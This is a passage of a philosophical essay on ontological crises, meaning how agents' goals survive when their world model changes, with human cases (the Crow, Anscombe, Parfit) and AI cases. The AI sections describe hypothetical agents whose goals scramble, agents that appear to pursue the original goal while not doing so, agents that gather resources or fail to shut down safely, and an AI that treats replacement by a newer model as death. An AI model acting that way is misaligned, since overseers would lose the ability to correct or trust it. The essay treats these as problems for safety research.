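The post suggests testing for cancellation by asking whether lacking the object is in some way bad from the person's own point of view. Someone who wants tea only if there is sugar probably has an unconditional desire for tea with sugar, and running out of sugar thwarts it. McDaniel and Bradley had suggested that wanting a friend to be happy is conditional on this not having terrible consequences, such as a billion deaths. The post argues that such consequences would outweigh the desire, not cancel it, because the person would still be sorry that the friend was unhappy. Bradley agreed in a comment. By this test, the physician's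 desire is thwarted, but the desire to please Zeus is cancelled in a former worshipper who feels no regret at failing to do so.

Some philosophers doubt that we need this third category. Much of the case for it rests on desires that Derek Parfit called conditional on their own persistence, such as wanting to swim when the moon rises. In a typical example, Tom wants to eat, loses his appetite, and then eats anyway to avoid offending his host. McDaniel and Bradley deny that eating then satisfied his earlier desire. Shaw (2020), in *Desire and Satisfaction*, replies that "satisfied" has several senses and that the puzzle disappears once we choose one. What Tom wanted did happen, but eating did not end his hunger, as it normally would have.

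This is a good reply in Tom's case. But Shaw assumes, as McDaniel and Bradley do, that every proposition is either true or false, and Strawson would say that "Zeus is pleased" is neither. So one can agree with Shaw about appetites and still think some goals lapse.

Some desires are not conditional on the person continuing to have them. In one of Shaw's examples, Alice wants David Bowie's "Heroes" played at her funeral, and this gives her executor a reason to play it even though she no longer wants anything. Suppose she had instead asked the executor to please Apollo by burning incense. Her death would not cancel that wish either, but an executor who did not believe in Apollo could carry out only the part about burning incense.

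### Goals with an empty part

Suppose a hospital's founder left instructions to feed the patients, heat the wards and pray for the founder's release from purgatory, but the present trustees do not believe in purgatory. The instructions about food and heating are still clear. How the goal's parts combine determines what happens to the goal as a whole.

If success means doing all three, the trustees can never succeed, though they can still fail by letting the patients starve. If the goal is a total score, U = f + h + p, for food, heating and purgatory, and p is undefined in every state, then strictly U is undefined too. The trustees would sensibly maximise f + h, but that requires a new rule for dropping undefined terms. A machine like the coin-collecting robot would crash unless someone had programmed it with that rule.

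The case is harder if the founder wrote "feed the patients, so that their prayers may release me from purgatory". One trustee might think the founder wanted to help the sick and mentioned purgatory because everyone did. Another might think the founder would have spent nothing on them without the hope of release. *Theorizing about desire* (2008) describes a similar disagreement about a child who wants to be a fireman when he grows up. It is natural to say that this desire is conditional on his still wanting it as an adult. The philosopher Liz Harman suggests it is unconditional and the child just hadn't thought it through.

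The trustees might imagine asking the founder, "Would you want the patients fed even if there were no purgatory?" But the founder may never have considered this, and people can be wrong about what they would want if they lost a belief. If the question has no answer, it is indeterminate whether the goal has lapsed. The trustees can still treat the goal like an ambiguous order for dephlogisticated air, and go on feeding the patients unless they have a better use for the money.

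### Counting coups

The philosopher Jonathan Lear's *Radical Hope* (2006) is about people who lost their central goals without any change of scientific theory. The Crow were nomadic buffalo hunters in the western United States who, late in the nineteenth century, had to move to a reservation. Their chief, Plenty Coups, recalled decades later that when the buffalo went away his people's hearts fell to the ground, and added, "After this nothing happened." Lear asks what this could mean if it expressed more than sadness. He says in the University of Notre Dame's *Radical Hope Retrospective* that he does not claim in the book to know what Plenty Coups meant.

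Charles Taylor (2007) explains Lear's answer in *A Different Kind of Courage*. A coup was an act of bravery in battle, such as planting a stick in front of the enemy, after which the warrior had to defend that line or die. Lear thinks such acts mattered because a people who followed the herds had to keep making rivals recognise its shifting boundaries. A warrior could try to hold the line and fail. After the wars between tribes ended, nobody could even try, because planting a stick no longer had that meaning. Lear compares this with ordering a buffalo burger. A diner might be unable to have one because the last buffalo is dead, but if there were no longer any restaurants, nothing anyone did could count as ordering.

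By the definition above, the goal of counting coup had not lapsed. The Crow could still describe exactly what achieving it would have involved, and they still believed in warriors, enemies and sticks. Their world had changed, whereas de Blanc's agent gets a new model of an unchanged world.

Dreyfus (2009), in *Comments on Jonathan Lear’s Radical Hope*, similarly objects that Lear wavers between a way of life becoming impossible and its becoming unintelligible. People who lose someone they love can wish to have them back, but people who fall out of love may be unable to understand what they ever saw in the other person. Dreyfus argues that both of Lear's restaurant cases involve mere impossibility, because in both one can feel nostalgic for buffalo burgers. Lear (2009), in *Response to Hubert Dreyfus and Nancy Sherman*, answers that describing the problem in terms of theoretical reason makes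 it easy to miss a breakdown of practical intelligibility. This seems a fair reply, since someone can understand an act perfectly and still have no way to make it part of a life. Baker (2008), in *Vulnerabilities of Morality*, notes that the Crow could still reason about food, shelter and schools for their children. But they lacked a conception of the good life that they could live by.

There is also evidence that counting coups was not impossible for good. The National Park Service's *Joseph Medicine Crow* lists four deeds that a Crow had to perform to become a chief:

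1. touch or strike the first enemy to fall
2. wrestle a weapon from an enemy
3. enter an enemy camp at night and steal a horse
4. command a war party successfully

Joseph Medicine Crow, who was born on the reservation in 1913, performed all four deeds as an American soldier in the Second World War. According to WNYC's *Joseph Medicine Crow, last Crow tribe war chief, dies at 102*, the White House credited him with stealing 50 horses from an SS camp. The Montana Office of Public Instruction says that the time for counting coups in the traditional sense had passed, but still describes him as able to count the four. If the goal was only to perform the deeds on the list, it could still be achieved in another war. If it was also to make rival tribes respect a Crow boundary, stealing German horses did not achieve it. Nobody had needed to distinguish these goals while the Crow were fighting their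 neighbours, because the same deeds served both.

Decades later, Nina Sanders, a Crow curator, spent a year arguing over how to present an exhibition of Crow art and history at the Field Museum in Chicago. At a Crow ceremony that followed a parade on the University of Chicago campus, a tribal leader told her, "You have counted coups today." Lear thinks this revived the old concept in a form that Plenty Coups could not have imagined. The leader's remark extends the concept much further than Medicine Crow's deeds did, since there was no battle.

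The goal of being courageous is closer to a real lapse. The Crow had understood courage through deeds of war, so without war it was unclear what counted as courage. Lear argues that Plenty Coups developed a "thinner" concept, in which courage means facing danger clear-sightedly, even before knowing what a good life would now be. A dream had foretold the end of the old life and advised the Crow to listen and learn like the chickadee. Plenty Coups led them into farming and a wary alliance with the United States, encouraged young people to go to university, and took delegations to Washington that helped the Crow keep large territories.

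Sitting Bull, the Sioux chief, thought cooperating with the government was dishonourable. Lear does not say whether he or Plenty Coups was right, but Taylor thinks Plenty Coups responded more realistically to the situation. Plenty Coups's policy may have been more realistic, but that doesn't show that courage had always meant what he took it to mean. Sitting Bull's refusal to yield also preserved part of the old concept. If courage survived, it did so only after the Crow had chosen which part of the concept to keep.

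### Words that survive the loss of a belief

The Crow knew that something had gone. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1958), in *Modern Moral Philosophy*, argued that a moral concept can lose its sense without its users noticing. Her example was the word "ought", and her argument goes roughly like this:

1. The ordinary use of "ought" is harmless. A machine ought to have oil because it runs badly without it.
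2. Christians thought that God's law required people to be virtuous. "Ought" therefore came to suggest a verdict, as if from a court.
3. Many people later stopped believing in a divine lawgiver but went on using the word with the same special emphasis.
4. A verdict requires a law or a judge. Without either, the moral "ought" has only "mesmeric force".

Anscombe compared this to people who still call one another criminals after abolishing and forgetting criminal law and its courts. She advised philosophers to drop the moral "ought", if they could, and to use words such as "unjust" instead.

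If Anscombe is right, regret is not a reliable test of whether a goal has lapsed, because people may feel terrible about doing what they morally ought not to do even when there is no longer a definite standard they have failed to meet. But her account also suggests that the practical loss may be small. Aristotle had no word for "illicit", she says, but one could describe the same actions at greater length in his terms, as contrary to a virtue that people must have in order not to be bad human beings. Someone whose goal was to do nothing illicit could therefore go on avoiding the same actions, and would lose only the hope of a favourable verdict.

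A common objection is that believers need a moral "ought" as well, because they must first judge that they ought to obey God. Anscombe thought this begged the question. If people kept using "verdict" as a solemn word with no meaning, they could likewise insist on a Verdict about whether to accept the verdicts of real judges. That is a good answer to the objection, but it doesn't prove that the modern word is empty. "Goodbye" began as "God be with you", and atheists use it without confusion because it has acquired another use. Defenders of the moral "ought" need to say what its new use is, and Anscombe found their attempts "very fishy".

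Alasdair MacIntyre (1981), in *After Virtue*, made a similar argument using the history of taboo. Captain Cook's sailors were surprised to find that Polynesian men and women were not allowed to eat together. The islanders explained that it was taboo, but could say little about what "taboo" meant. About forty years later, in 1819, King Kamehameha II abolished the taboos in Hawaii, easily in MacIntyre's account. Drawing on the anthropologists Franz Steiner and Mary Douglas, MacIntyre suggests that such rules first make sense as part of a wider view of the world, and look arbitrary once people have forgotten that view. He thinks the same has happened to "good" and "right". He compares philosophers who analyse these words without their history to imaginary Polynesian philosophers debating whether taboo is a special property or an expression of disapproval.

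MacIntyre admits that his account of the Polynesians is partly speculative, and the evidence is weak. They may have understood the word well but had trouble explaining it to foreign sailors, or preferred not to. The abolition also met armed resistance from the king's cousin Kekuaokalani, who died in battle that December fighting for the old rules. MacIntyre's better evidence about modern morality is that people argue as if there were a shared standard but cannot settle their disagreements. Even that is inconclusive, because people can disagree for a long time about a question that has an answer.

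Suppose MacIntyre is right about taboo. People who want to avoid everything taboo can still follow the rules they have learned. But in a new case, such as a meal on an English ship, they cannot work out whether the rules apply, because they have forgotten the reasons for them. Their goal has therefore partly lapsed.

Both arguments resemble Kuhn's account of how a term depends on the theory around it. But unlike in his cases, people did not have to replace the old moral theory with a better one. They could forget it, or stop believing it, and still keep its vocabulary.

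### Losing faith in God

Dai argued that losing faith is a mild ontological crisis, if it is one at all, because the rest of the believer's model stays the same. One reader replied that it might be much harder to deal with learning that something isn't real than learning that it isn't fundamental. Coins still exist in particle physics, even if it is hard to say which particles they are, but nothing in an atheist's model corresponds to God.

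Another reader described a believer who ranks avoiding God's displeasure absolutely above everything. Philosophers call this a lexical ordering, because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. Suppose plan A has a 50.01 per cent chance of pleasing God but ruins a village, while plan B has a 50 per cent chance of pleasing God and makes the village prosper. The believer must choose A. Exact ties are rare, so the fate of the village, like every other lower-ranked concern, almost never affects a decision. If the highest goal lapses, the lower ones decide everything, although the believer may have had little reason to think carefully about them.

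Most believers probably give God's wishes great but limited weight. Let p be the probability that God exists, g the chance that a plan pleases God if so, w the importance of pleasing God, and b the value of everything else the plan achieves. If the goal counts for nothing when God does not exist, the plan's expected value is

p × w × g + b.

As p falls, b gradually matters more. With a lexical ordering, however, the believer still chooses plan A even if p is one in a billion, because A is still slightly more likely to please God. The believer switches to B only if p is exactly zero, or if they decide that "God" does not refer to anything definite enough to have a probability.

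Dai doubted that anyone has a lexical ordering, because religious people often break what they take to be God's commands. He added that someone who did have one would go on acting as if God existed, because a careful reasoner should not give God's existence a probability of zero. These replies support his view that losing faith is usually mild for people. They would be less reassuring about an artificial agent, since its designers could give it a lexical ordering.

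The same reader raised the case of a believer whose entire ethics follows from the rule that we ought to do what God wants. Without God, this person has no rules left. The reader suggested replacing the rule with "do what God would want, if God existed", which is no stranger than taking a fictional character as a role model. This restores some rules, but different conceptions of God would give different ones, and the former believer would have to choose between them. Dai doubted that anyone's values depend on a single rule like this. He thought people who lose the rule mostly keep acting as they did before.

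### Stopping, scrambling and acting on what remains

In 2011 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI safety, considered what an artificial agent might do if nobody managed to translate its goal into its new ontology. He distinguished five outcomes:

| Outcome | Armstrong's comment | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| The agent no longer understands the world | very unlikely | none |
| Its goal is completely scrambled, and it cannot affect how well it does | uncertain how likely | low |
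| Its goal is completely scrambled, but it can affect how well it does | people may notice the change | very high |
| Its goal resembles the old one with a lot of noise | people may not notice | maximal |
| Its goal resembles the old one with a little noise | some precautions may still work | high |

He thought the first outcome unlikely because the agent's own observations and reasoning would normally have led it to the new model. The second might leave the agent inactive, since no action would seem better than any other.

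Armstrong's example of a scrambled goal is an agent that wants to maximise pleasure over time and then learns about relativity. It might send happy people travelling at close to the speed of light, or forbid them to move. Either choice could follow from a definite reading of "time". At 0.8 times the speed of light, an 80-year life lasts about 133 years measured from the ground, so an agent that counts ground time has a reason to accelerate people. If it counts the time people experience before some fixed date on the ground, it has a reason to keep them still, because travellers at that speed experience only 0.6 years for each year on the ground.

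In this example, the danger is that the old goal stops giving clear guidance and the agent acts on a definite substitute that nobody would have chosen. Armstrong considers heavy noise more dangerous than complete scrambling because the agent may still appear to be pursuing its original goal. If Anscombe is right about "ought", people have similarly acted on a word that still felt the same after it had lost its meaning.

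Several readers thought that Armstrong was too optimistic about agents stopping. One pointed out that if the top-level goal stopped making any difference, another part of the program, such as one that manages memory, might keep working towards its own goal and come to direct the agent's behaviour. Another argued that an agent that could hardly affect its score might gather resources to find out whether it could after all, or act on tiny probabilities that it could.

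The first of these readers added that an agent with an incoherent goal has no reason to shut down safely, because it has no reason to do anything in particular. Its designers would have to make shutting down part of its goal in advance, in terms that would still make sense after its world model changed. The instruction would also have to cover a partial lapse. An agent that stopped only when it could no longer judge any state by its goal would keep running with most of the goal missing, but stopping at the first state it could not judge would mean shutting down over a borderline case such as a half-melted coin.

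## Whether there is a correct way to carry a goal over

An agent whose goal is undefined for some states could try to repair the goal instead of shutting down. It would have to restate the goal in the terms of its new model, and it is disputed whether any restatement is more correct than another. One view is that there is a sensible default, which any such agent should follow unless it has a special reason not to. Others suspect that nothing determines which restatement the agent should choose.

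### Valuing the parts as one valued the whole

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that if X turns out to consist of Y, one should by default feel about Y the way one felt about X. He made this argument in *Rescuing the utility function*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in mathematics and AI safety.

His example is an imaginary species that values warmth for its own sake. Its members want the world around them to be warm, and would not settle for an illusion of warmth. Then scientists prove that heat is the disordered kinetic energy of particles, and picturing fast particles gives nobody a pleasant feeling. Members of the species might despair, concluding that the universe contains no heat, only particles that have no temperature of their own. Or they might conclude that valuable things can be made of parts, and that a bowl of hot water still contains exactly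 what they wanted. Those who react in this second way adopt the rule of imagining warmth whenever they think of fast particles, which attaches their emotions to the new model.

Yudkowsky thinks this despair mixes up a claim about physics, that heat is not among the basic ingredients of the universe, with a claim about value, that only basic ingredients are worth wanting. The first doesn't imply the second, and he considers the second a strange demand, since nobody had reason to expect that the categories people are born with would match the lowest level of physics. He suggests that someone who grew up knowing what heat is, and whom nobody had encouraged to panic about it, would probably like warm summers as much as anyone else.

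The argument is convincing when the new theory offers one obvious candidate for Y, but even heat has more than one. Measured from the freezing point, a pool of 50 tonnes of water at 5 °C has about 12,500 times as much thermal energy as a quarter-litre cup of tea at 80 °C. A species that valued total disordered kinetic energy would prefer the pool. Its members would see at once that they should value something closer to the average energy per molecule, because the tea feels warm and the pool does not. So they would still rely on the old feeling to choose between the two quantities.

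Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can decide whether to rescue a value just by wanting to be consistent. He compares three agents. The first has feelings about warmth and is confused about what to do with them. The second has erased those feelings and does not want them back. The third values disordered kinetic energy the way people value warmth. The second and third are both consistent, and neither wants to become the other. He therefore addresses his argument only to the first agent. He appeals to the intuition that, if you have to sort out the confusion somehow, it doesn't seem sensible to end up caring about nothing.

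Human beings remain in the first state whatever they decide. Someone who becomes convinced that nothing matters still has the old emotions and may recover. One reader of Dai's essay on ontological crises described being depressed for about two weeks after concluding that the universe had no meaning, then realising that they cared about things anyway. An artificial agent that can rewrite its own code might turn itself into the second kind of agent. No argument for rescuing the value would then persuade it, so its designers would have to settle the matter before the crisis.

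### Chili peppers and caloric

Yudkowsky's default gives a less definite answer when X turns out to be two things. Suppose the species valued the heat of fireplaces and chili peppers as a single kind of warmth, and physicists then discovered that only the fireplace is hot. The species might decide that there are two kinds of valuable warmth, or the discovery might change how it feels about chili peppers. Yudkowsky calls this a more complicated rescue and does not say which outcome would be right.

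The choice also depends on which science one consults. In 1997 physiologists identified the receptor on nerve cells that responds to capsaicin, the substance that makes chili peppers hot. Temperatures above about 43 °C also activate it. A chili pepper and a painfully hot fire therefore have something special in common for a physiologist, though not for a physicist. The question "What does X consist of?" can have several true answers, each of which would extend the old value to different things.

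In the third case the species falsely believes that heat is a fluid called caloric, as many eighteenth-century chemists did, and has decided that caloric is what makes warmth good. When scientists discard caloric, the species could look for the most similar thing that exists, which might be electricity, or it could give up on warmth. Yudkowsky prefers what he calls "rewind and rescue", in which the species goes back to the feeling it had before anyone thought of caloric and attaches that feeling to the new model. Similarly, he recommends that people who believed goodness is whatever God commands, and who then stop believing in God, return to the moral feelings that the theory was supposed to explain instead of searching for the nearest thing to a god.

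Going back is impossible when no earlier feeling exists. Yudkowsky imagines aliens born with a sense that their Hive Queen knows everything and that right action is whatever the Queen commands. If they discover that the Queen is not omniscient, they have no older feeling to return to. They could accept commands from a Queen who merely knows a lot, or try to build one who knows more. (He thinks they would most likely ask the Queen.)

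Going back can also discard too much. Christian theology, including the belief that God created all souls equal, seems to have helped people develop explicit opposition to slavery. An atheist who returned to the feelings of an infant would lose that opposition along with the theology. But Yudkowsky notes that most explicit moral theories may be incoherent or evil, so keeping all of them could be worse. He regards several policies as internally consistent and leaves open how much to keep.

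### Too many translations or none

Dai asked what would be wrong with concluding that the problem has no solution. People dislike arbitrariness in morality, so a translation of their values into physics would have to be principled enough for them to accept. But evolution assembled the everyday world model piecemeal and without foresight, and there may be no principled way to translate it. Dai thought despair might be a legitimate response in that case. Dai also doubted that people can count on their values still looking normal under a new theory, which Yudkowsky's default is meant to ensure.

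One reader objected that the problem has too many solutions rather than too few. If the only requirement is that the coin-collecting robot still collect coins in an ordinary house, a huge number of utility functions over particle states will meet it, differing only about unfamiliar situations. The reader thought there would be no solution only if people insisted that their translated morality be the only possible one.

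The two positions are closer than they look, and differ over whether a solution must be unique. If a thousand translations fit the old goal and nothing favours any of them, someone willing to choose arbitrarily can use any of the thousand, but someone who refuses to has no acceptable translation. An owner who wants coins collected has little reason to insist on a unique translation. A person deciding what counts as suffering might, because a decision that seems arbitrary would be hard to justify to those who suffer as a result.

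Another reader suggested that the old goal already has a meaning in the new model. The robot's cameras and software produced its old model from the physical world, so one could score an arrangement of particles by working out which old-model state the robot would have formed on encountering it, then applying the old utility function to that state. This is the U∘φ of the formal methods, with φ fixed by how the robot perceives. It removes the arbitrariness but preserves every mistake the robot was liable to make. For example, the translation counts a foil-wrapped chocolate as a coin if the chocolate would have fooled the old robot.

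None of this helps when part of the old model corresponds to nothing real. Yudkowsky's default begins "if X turns out to consist of Y", and caloric does not consist of anything. The reader who told Dai that unreal things pose a harder problem than non-fundamental ones also argued that if everything in an agent's model is real, and everything real can be reduced to physics and logic, then it must be possible to restate the agent's goal in basic terms. That seems right, but there may be more than one such restatement, as the two candidates for heat show.

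### Criteria that guide the choice

Kuhn thought scientists face a similar difficulty when they choose between theories. In his view, they agree that a theory should be accurate, consistent, broad in scope, simple and fruitful. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he regarded these standards as values that guide a choice, not rules that determine it. Two scientists can weigh simplicity and scope differently and disagree without either being irrational. In Kuhn's words, there is "no neutral algorithm for theory choice". Philosophers call this methodological incommensurability, to distinguish it from the claim that theories sort things into incompatible kinds. Feyerabend held the stronger view that, for every rule of method anyone had proposed, scientists had at some point made progress by breaking it.

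One can judge restatements of a goal by similar standards. An accurate restatement agrees with the old goal about clear cases. One with broad scope gives a verdict on many new cases. It should also be simple and fit the agent's other goals. These standards conflict even for the species that valued warmth:

- **"High temperature"** is simple and covers fires and hot baths, but leaves out chili peppers.
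- **"Whatever activates the capsaicin receptor"** covers chili peppers and painful fires, but leaves out a pleasantly warm bath.
- **"High temperature or capsaicin"** covers all of these, but it is a list of two unrelated things, and it excludes mustard, which also tastes hot, without giving any reason to.

A species that cared most about simplicity would choose the first, and one that cared most about the old cases would choose the third.

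Choosing between restatements of a goal is in one respect harder than choosing between theories. Scientists may adopt a theory for its simplicity and later find that one of its predictions fails, but no measurement could show that mustard had been warm all along in the sense that mattered. The nearest equivalent to such a test is to ask the members of the species how they feel about mustard, and they may disagree, or change their minds once they learn how it works.

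It is easier in another respect, because agreement with the clear cases works almost like a rule. A restatement of "collect coins" that led the robot to ignore pennies would be wrong. Kuhn's account allows for this, since scientists who disagree about which of two theories is better can still agree that a third is hopeless.

AI researcher Jessica Taylor argues that choosing the translation that distorts the old model least does not avoid the need to weigh criteria. Someone would first have to decide how to measure distortion, and she thinks this decision looks more like a preference than a requirement of rationality. For example, de Blanc's measure penalises treating a likely event as nearly impossible much more heavily than a measure based on squared errors does, so the two can favour different translations.

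### MacIntyre's test

MacIntyre believed there is a better way to judge a new account than by weighing its virtues. His 1977 essay *Epistemological crises, dramatic narrative, and the philosophy of science* begins with ordinary people whose understanding of their lives collapses. One thought his employers valued him and is suddenly fired, and another is rejected by a club whose members he took to be close friends. Learning that the old beliefs were false does not end such a crisis. MacIntyre thought the person also needs a new narrative that explains how he could reasonably have held them and how they could have misled him so badly.

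MacIntyre applied the same idea to science to argue against Kuhn's picture of paradigms as completely incommensurable. A successor theory is better than its rivals if it can explain why the old theory worked as well as it did and why it broke down where it did. On this view, narratives can become more adequate over time, although nobody can be sure that the latest one won't be replaced.

MacIntyre's test was for beliefs. A version for goals might require two things of a restatement:

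1. It explains why the old goal seemed worth pursuing to someone with the old beliefs.
2. It identifies which of that person's efforts were misdirected, and why.

The test gives a clear result for caloric. If the goal was warmth, that explains why people wanted caloric, since the rooms they thought were full of it were comfortable. It also explains why weighing the caloric in a room to check the heating was a waste of time. Restating the goal in terms of electricity explains neither. So the test supports going back to the old feeling, and gives a better reason for doing so than Yudkowsky's remark that a confused person would probably find it more appealing.

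The test fails when two restatements explain the past equally well. If the robot's owner never considered arcade tokens, "collect coins" and "collect coins and tokens" give the same explanation of every coin the robot has collected and every mistake it has made. Only cases where the old goal led to disappointment can distinguish them, and there may not have been any.

A more serious difficulty is that one can explain why people pursued a goal without giving them a reason to continue. Suppose that a family has always avenged insults, and a historian shows that a reputation for revenge once protected its cattle where there were no courts. This explanation meets both requirements, since it accounts for the old goal and shows where the family's efforts are now misdirected. One descendant concludes that the goal was always security and supports the local police. Another concludes that the goal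 was a mistake and drops it. A third accepts the history and still thinks that honour matters. Explaining why a belief was wrong usually involves saying what is true instead, but one can explain a desire without saying what to want.

### Looking after one's own future

Most people have a special concern for their own future. They will go to the dentist to spare themselves pain next year, but would not usually do as much for a stranger. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that this concern should change once people understand what they are. The Stanford course notes *Can you be selfish without a self?* describe his 1984 view, which he called reductionism. It holds that being the same person as before consists only in narrower facts, such as facts about physical and mental continuity. Many people believe instead that a person's survival is a "further fact", over and above the continuity of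 a body and a mind.

Moore and Gottlieb, in *Never forget where you came from*, summarise the argument roughly as follows:

1. People think it is rational to care more about their own future than about other people's.
2. They assume that personal identity is what makes this rational.
3. Two imaginary cases show that it cannot be.
4. So identity is not what matters.

In the first case, the Combined Spectrum, a surgeon replaces some of a person's cells with cells that make the result more like somebody else, physically and mentally. If the surgeon replaces very few cells, almost nothing changes, and if the surgeon replaces all of them, the result is the other person. Parfit thought that somewhere in between, the question "Will that be me?" has no answer, even for someone who knows everything about the operation. In the second case, the Branch Line, a machine scans someone on Earth and builds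 an exact replica on Mars, and the original survives the scan for only a few days. The replica is not the original, since both are alive at once, yet the original seems to have as much reason to care about the replica's future as people ordinarily have to care about their own futures. Parfit (1987), in *A response*, concluded that concern should follow psychological connections such as memory and character.

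The old goal, "look after my own future", now has several possible restatements:

| Concern follows | Me tomorrow | Me in forty years | My replica on Mars |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same living body | full | full | none |
| a chain of overlapping memories and intentions, however caused | full | full | full |
| the number of direct psychological connections | nearly full | much less | nearly full |

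All three give nearly the same verdict about tomorrow, the case people have most experience of. Under the last, a young person might reasonably save less for old age. Parfit accepted that a person can rationally care less about a distant future self with whom they have few connections, but he thought that neglecting that self could be wrong in the same way as harming another person.

The philosopher Mark Johnston replied in the 1990s that the concern had never depended on a further fact. People look after themselves and their friends without first deciding what persons are made of. Many may also believe in souls, but their concern isn't based on that belief and can stay as it was if the belief turns out to be false. In a strange case like the replica, a person could reasonably extend the concern to someone else without concluding that identity never mattered in ordinary life.

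Johnston also thought Parfit's reasoning would prove too much. If identity does not matter because it consists only in facts about bodies and minds, then those facts should not matter either, because they consist only in facts about particles. Nobody cares about individual particles for their own sake, so nothing would matter. Yudkowsky's imaginary species makes the same mistake when it despairs about heat. Parfit answered that his argument applies only when the higher-level fact is just another way of describing the lower-level ones. He thought this was true of identity but not of pain.

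On Johnston's view, the self is like heat in Yudkowsky's examples, because people valued it before they had any theory of it, and learning what it consists of gives them no reason to stop. On Parfit's, the further fact is like caloric, and people who based their concern on it should reconsider. The advice to go back to the feeling before the theory does not settle the disagreement, because it is unclear whether the feeling or the theory came first. A sense that one will either survive completely or not at all may be part of the feeling itself.

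MacIntyre's test does not settle the question either, because Parfit and Johnston can both explain why the old view was attractive and where it went wrong. On Parfit's account, survival seemed to be all or nothing because people never meet replicas or half-replaced bodies, and this misled them into treating the boundary between themselves and others as deeper than it is. Johnston can reply that only the philosophical theory was mistaken and that everyday prudence was sound all along.

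When Parfit lost the belief, he reported that he found the change liberating and became less concerned about the rest of his own life, so his concern did depend partly on the theory. A contributor to one online discussion was instead distressed after becoming convinced that personal identity might not last through a night's sleep. Another replied that this new definition was not what the first had ever cared about, and advised listening to the parts of the mind that refused to accept it. People who value their future for different reasons may therefore need different restatements. If so, the correct answer could differ from person to person.

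How a concern is restated may also depend on its purpose. A third contributor valued the physical continuity of other people because it would be annoying to arrange lunch with someone and have this make no difference to what they later did. A replica who remembers the appointment serves that purpose as well as the original, but might not be as good as the original to someone whose friend had died.

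Johnston's later work suggests that metaphysics can threaten ordinary concerns. *Johnston versus Johnston* (Kowalczyk 2022) discusses his argument about "personites", which are like people but shorter-lived. One of them might begin when you are born and end on your fortieth birthday. Johnston argued that if personites exist, they have the same moral status as people. He found this untenable and concluded that they do not exist. If you study all night for a career you will begin at forty, for example, that personite does the work and gets none of the benefit. Kowalczyk uses material from Johnston's earlier debate with Parfit to argue that a plausible ethics is possible even if personites have that status. But anyone who worries about the argument lets a claim about what exists threaten everyday prudence, and the earlier Johnston thought that prudence did not need such support.

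Operators can copy, pause and restore AI systems, which makes some of Parfit's imaginary cases ordinary. Kulveit (2025), in *Do Not Tile the Lightcone with Your Confused Ontology*, warns against assuming that such a system must have a separate, persisting self that fears its own end. "I" could refer to a single conversation, to the trained network, or to a character that the network produces in many conversations at once. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) adds another candidate, a functional self that two separate systems could both have. In an example from *The Artificial Self*, which develops ideas like Kulveit's, an AI that identifies with its network may treat replacement by a newer model as death, while one that identifies with a whole family of models may treat it as growing older.

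Kulveit's main worry is that people's assumptions will come true. Language models learn to predict what is expected of them, so a system that people treat as an isolated individual may come to behave like one, and records of that behaviour may then be used to train its successors. Parfit's and Johnston's conclusions about persons left other people's attitudes to dentistry much the same, so those attitudes could be used to check the conclusions. That check is lost if a restatement of "self" changes the system until it fits, because a good fit is then not evidence that the restatement was right.

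### Goals after many revolutions

If each change of theory leaves an agent some choice about its goal, a series of changes could move the goal far from where it began. Gillis (2016), in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, argues that any mind able to survive such changes must be open to this drift. Gillis thinks people cope well because they do not have a single fixed set of values. A person thinks about an unsettling idea in the morning, again when hungry, and again after talking to a friend, each time falling back on whichever desires still make sense, and the results then merge. To Gillis, people with a very precise idea of who they are seem more brittle.

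Gillis argues that a standard example in AI safety, a machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips, would lose that goal by the time it was powerful. To be dangerous it would have to make scientific discoveries, and those discoveries would change its world model and, with it, its goal. Gillis admits that the new goal might be just as bad for us. But the argument infers too quickly that any mind must cope with a change of theory the way people do. A machine could use a new theory for its predictions and keep its old terms for its goals, and few scientific revolutions would leave it unsure what an ordinary paperclip is.

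Jessica Taylor's obliqueness thesis (2024) is more moderate. It denies both that an agent's goals are independent of its intelligence and that all sufficiently intelligent agents end up with the same goals. Taylor argues that more intelligent agents tend to adopt more realistic world models, that people state goals most naturally in terms of some model, and that no known method carries goals from one model to another without distortion. So goals change as intelligence grows, but need not converge. For example, paperclips are a natural thing to want at about the human level of intelligence, but become less natural as an agent's model gets further from everyday objects.

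In an online exchange, Dai replied that one researcher's failure to find a satisfactory method is very weak evidence that none exists. Dai had once hoped for a general procedure that could take an agent from any ontology to any other, and knew of no way to rule it out. Dai had also suggested earlier that there may be no solution, which is consistent because both were offered as possibilities. Given this uncertainty, Dai preferred that people keep control over the future so they can act on an answer if they find one. Taylor answered that past attempts to take charge of the whole future have mostly gone badly.

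*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts Taylor's thesis and adds that the drift has a direction. If it does, goals would drift much further over many revolutions. Suppose each revolution shifts a goal by a random amount of typical size σ, plus a constant bias b. After n revolutions the random shifts add up to about σ√n, because many of them cancel, while the biases add up to nb. With σ = 1 and b = 0.2, each contributes 5 after 25 revolutions. After 100, the random part has grown to 10 and the bias to 20. Over enough revolutions, a small tendency to choose the restatement that is easiest to satisfy would therefore shift a goal more than much larger random errors.

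An agent could limit the drift by translating the original goal each time instead of the latest version, so errors would not accumulate from one revolution to the next. But each translation would have to span a larger difference between theories, and the agent would still need to understand a vocabulary it last used many theories ago. The designers would also have to be confident that the original goal was better than anything the agent might learn to want later.

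People are rarely confident of that about their own ancestors. Yudkowsky considered letting one person look at where each way of extending human values would lead and reject any that horrified them. He then objected that the ancient Greeks might have been horrified to see how little later people would think of a glorious death in battle, and might have used the same veto to prevent the change.
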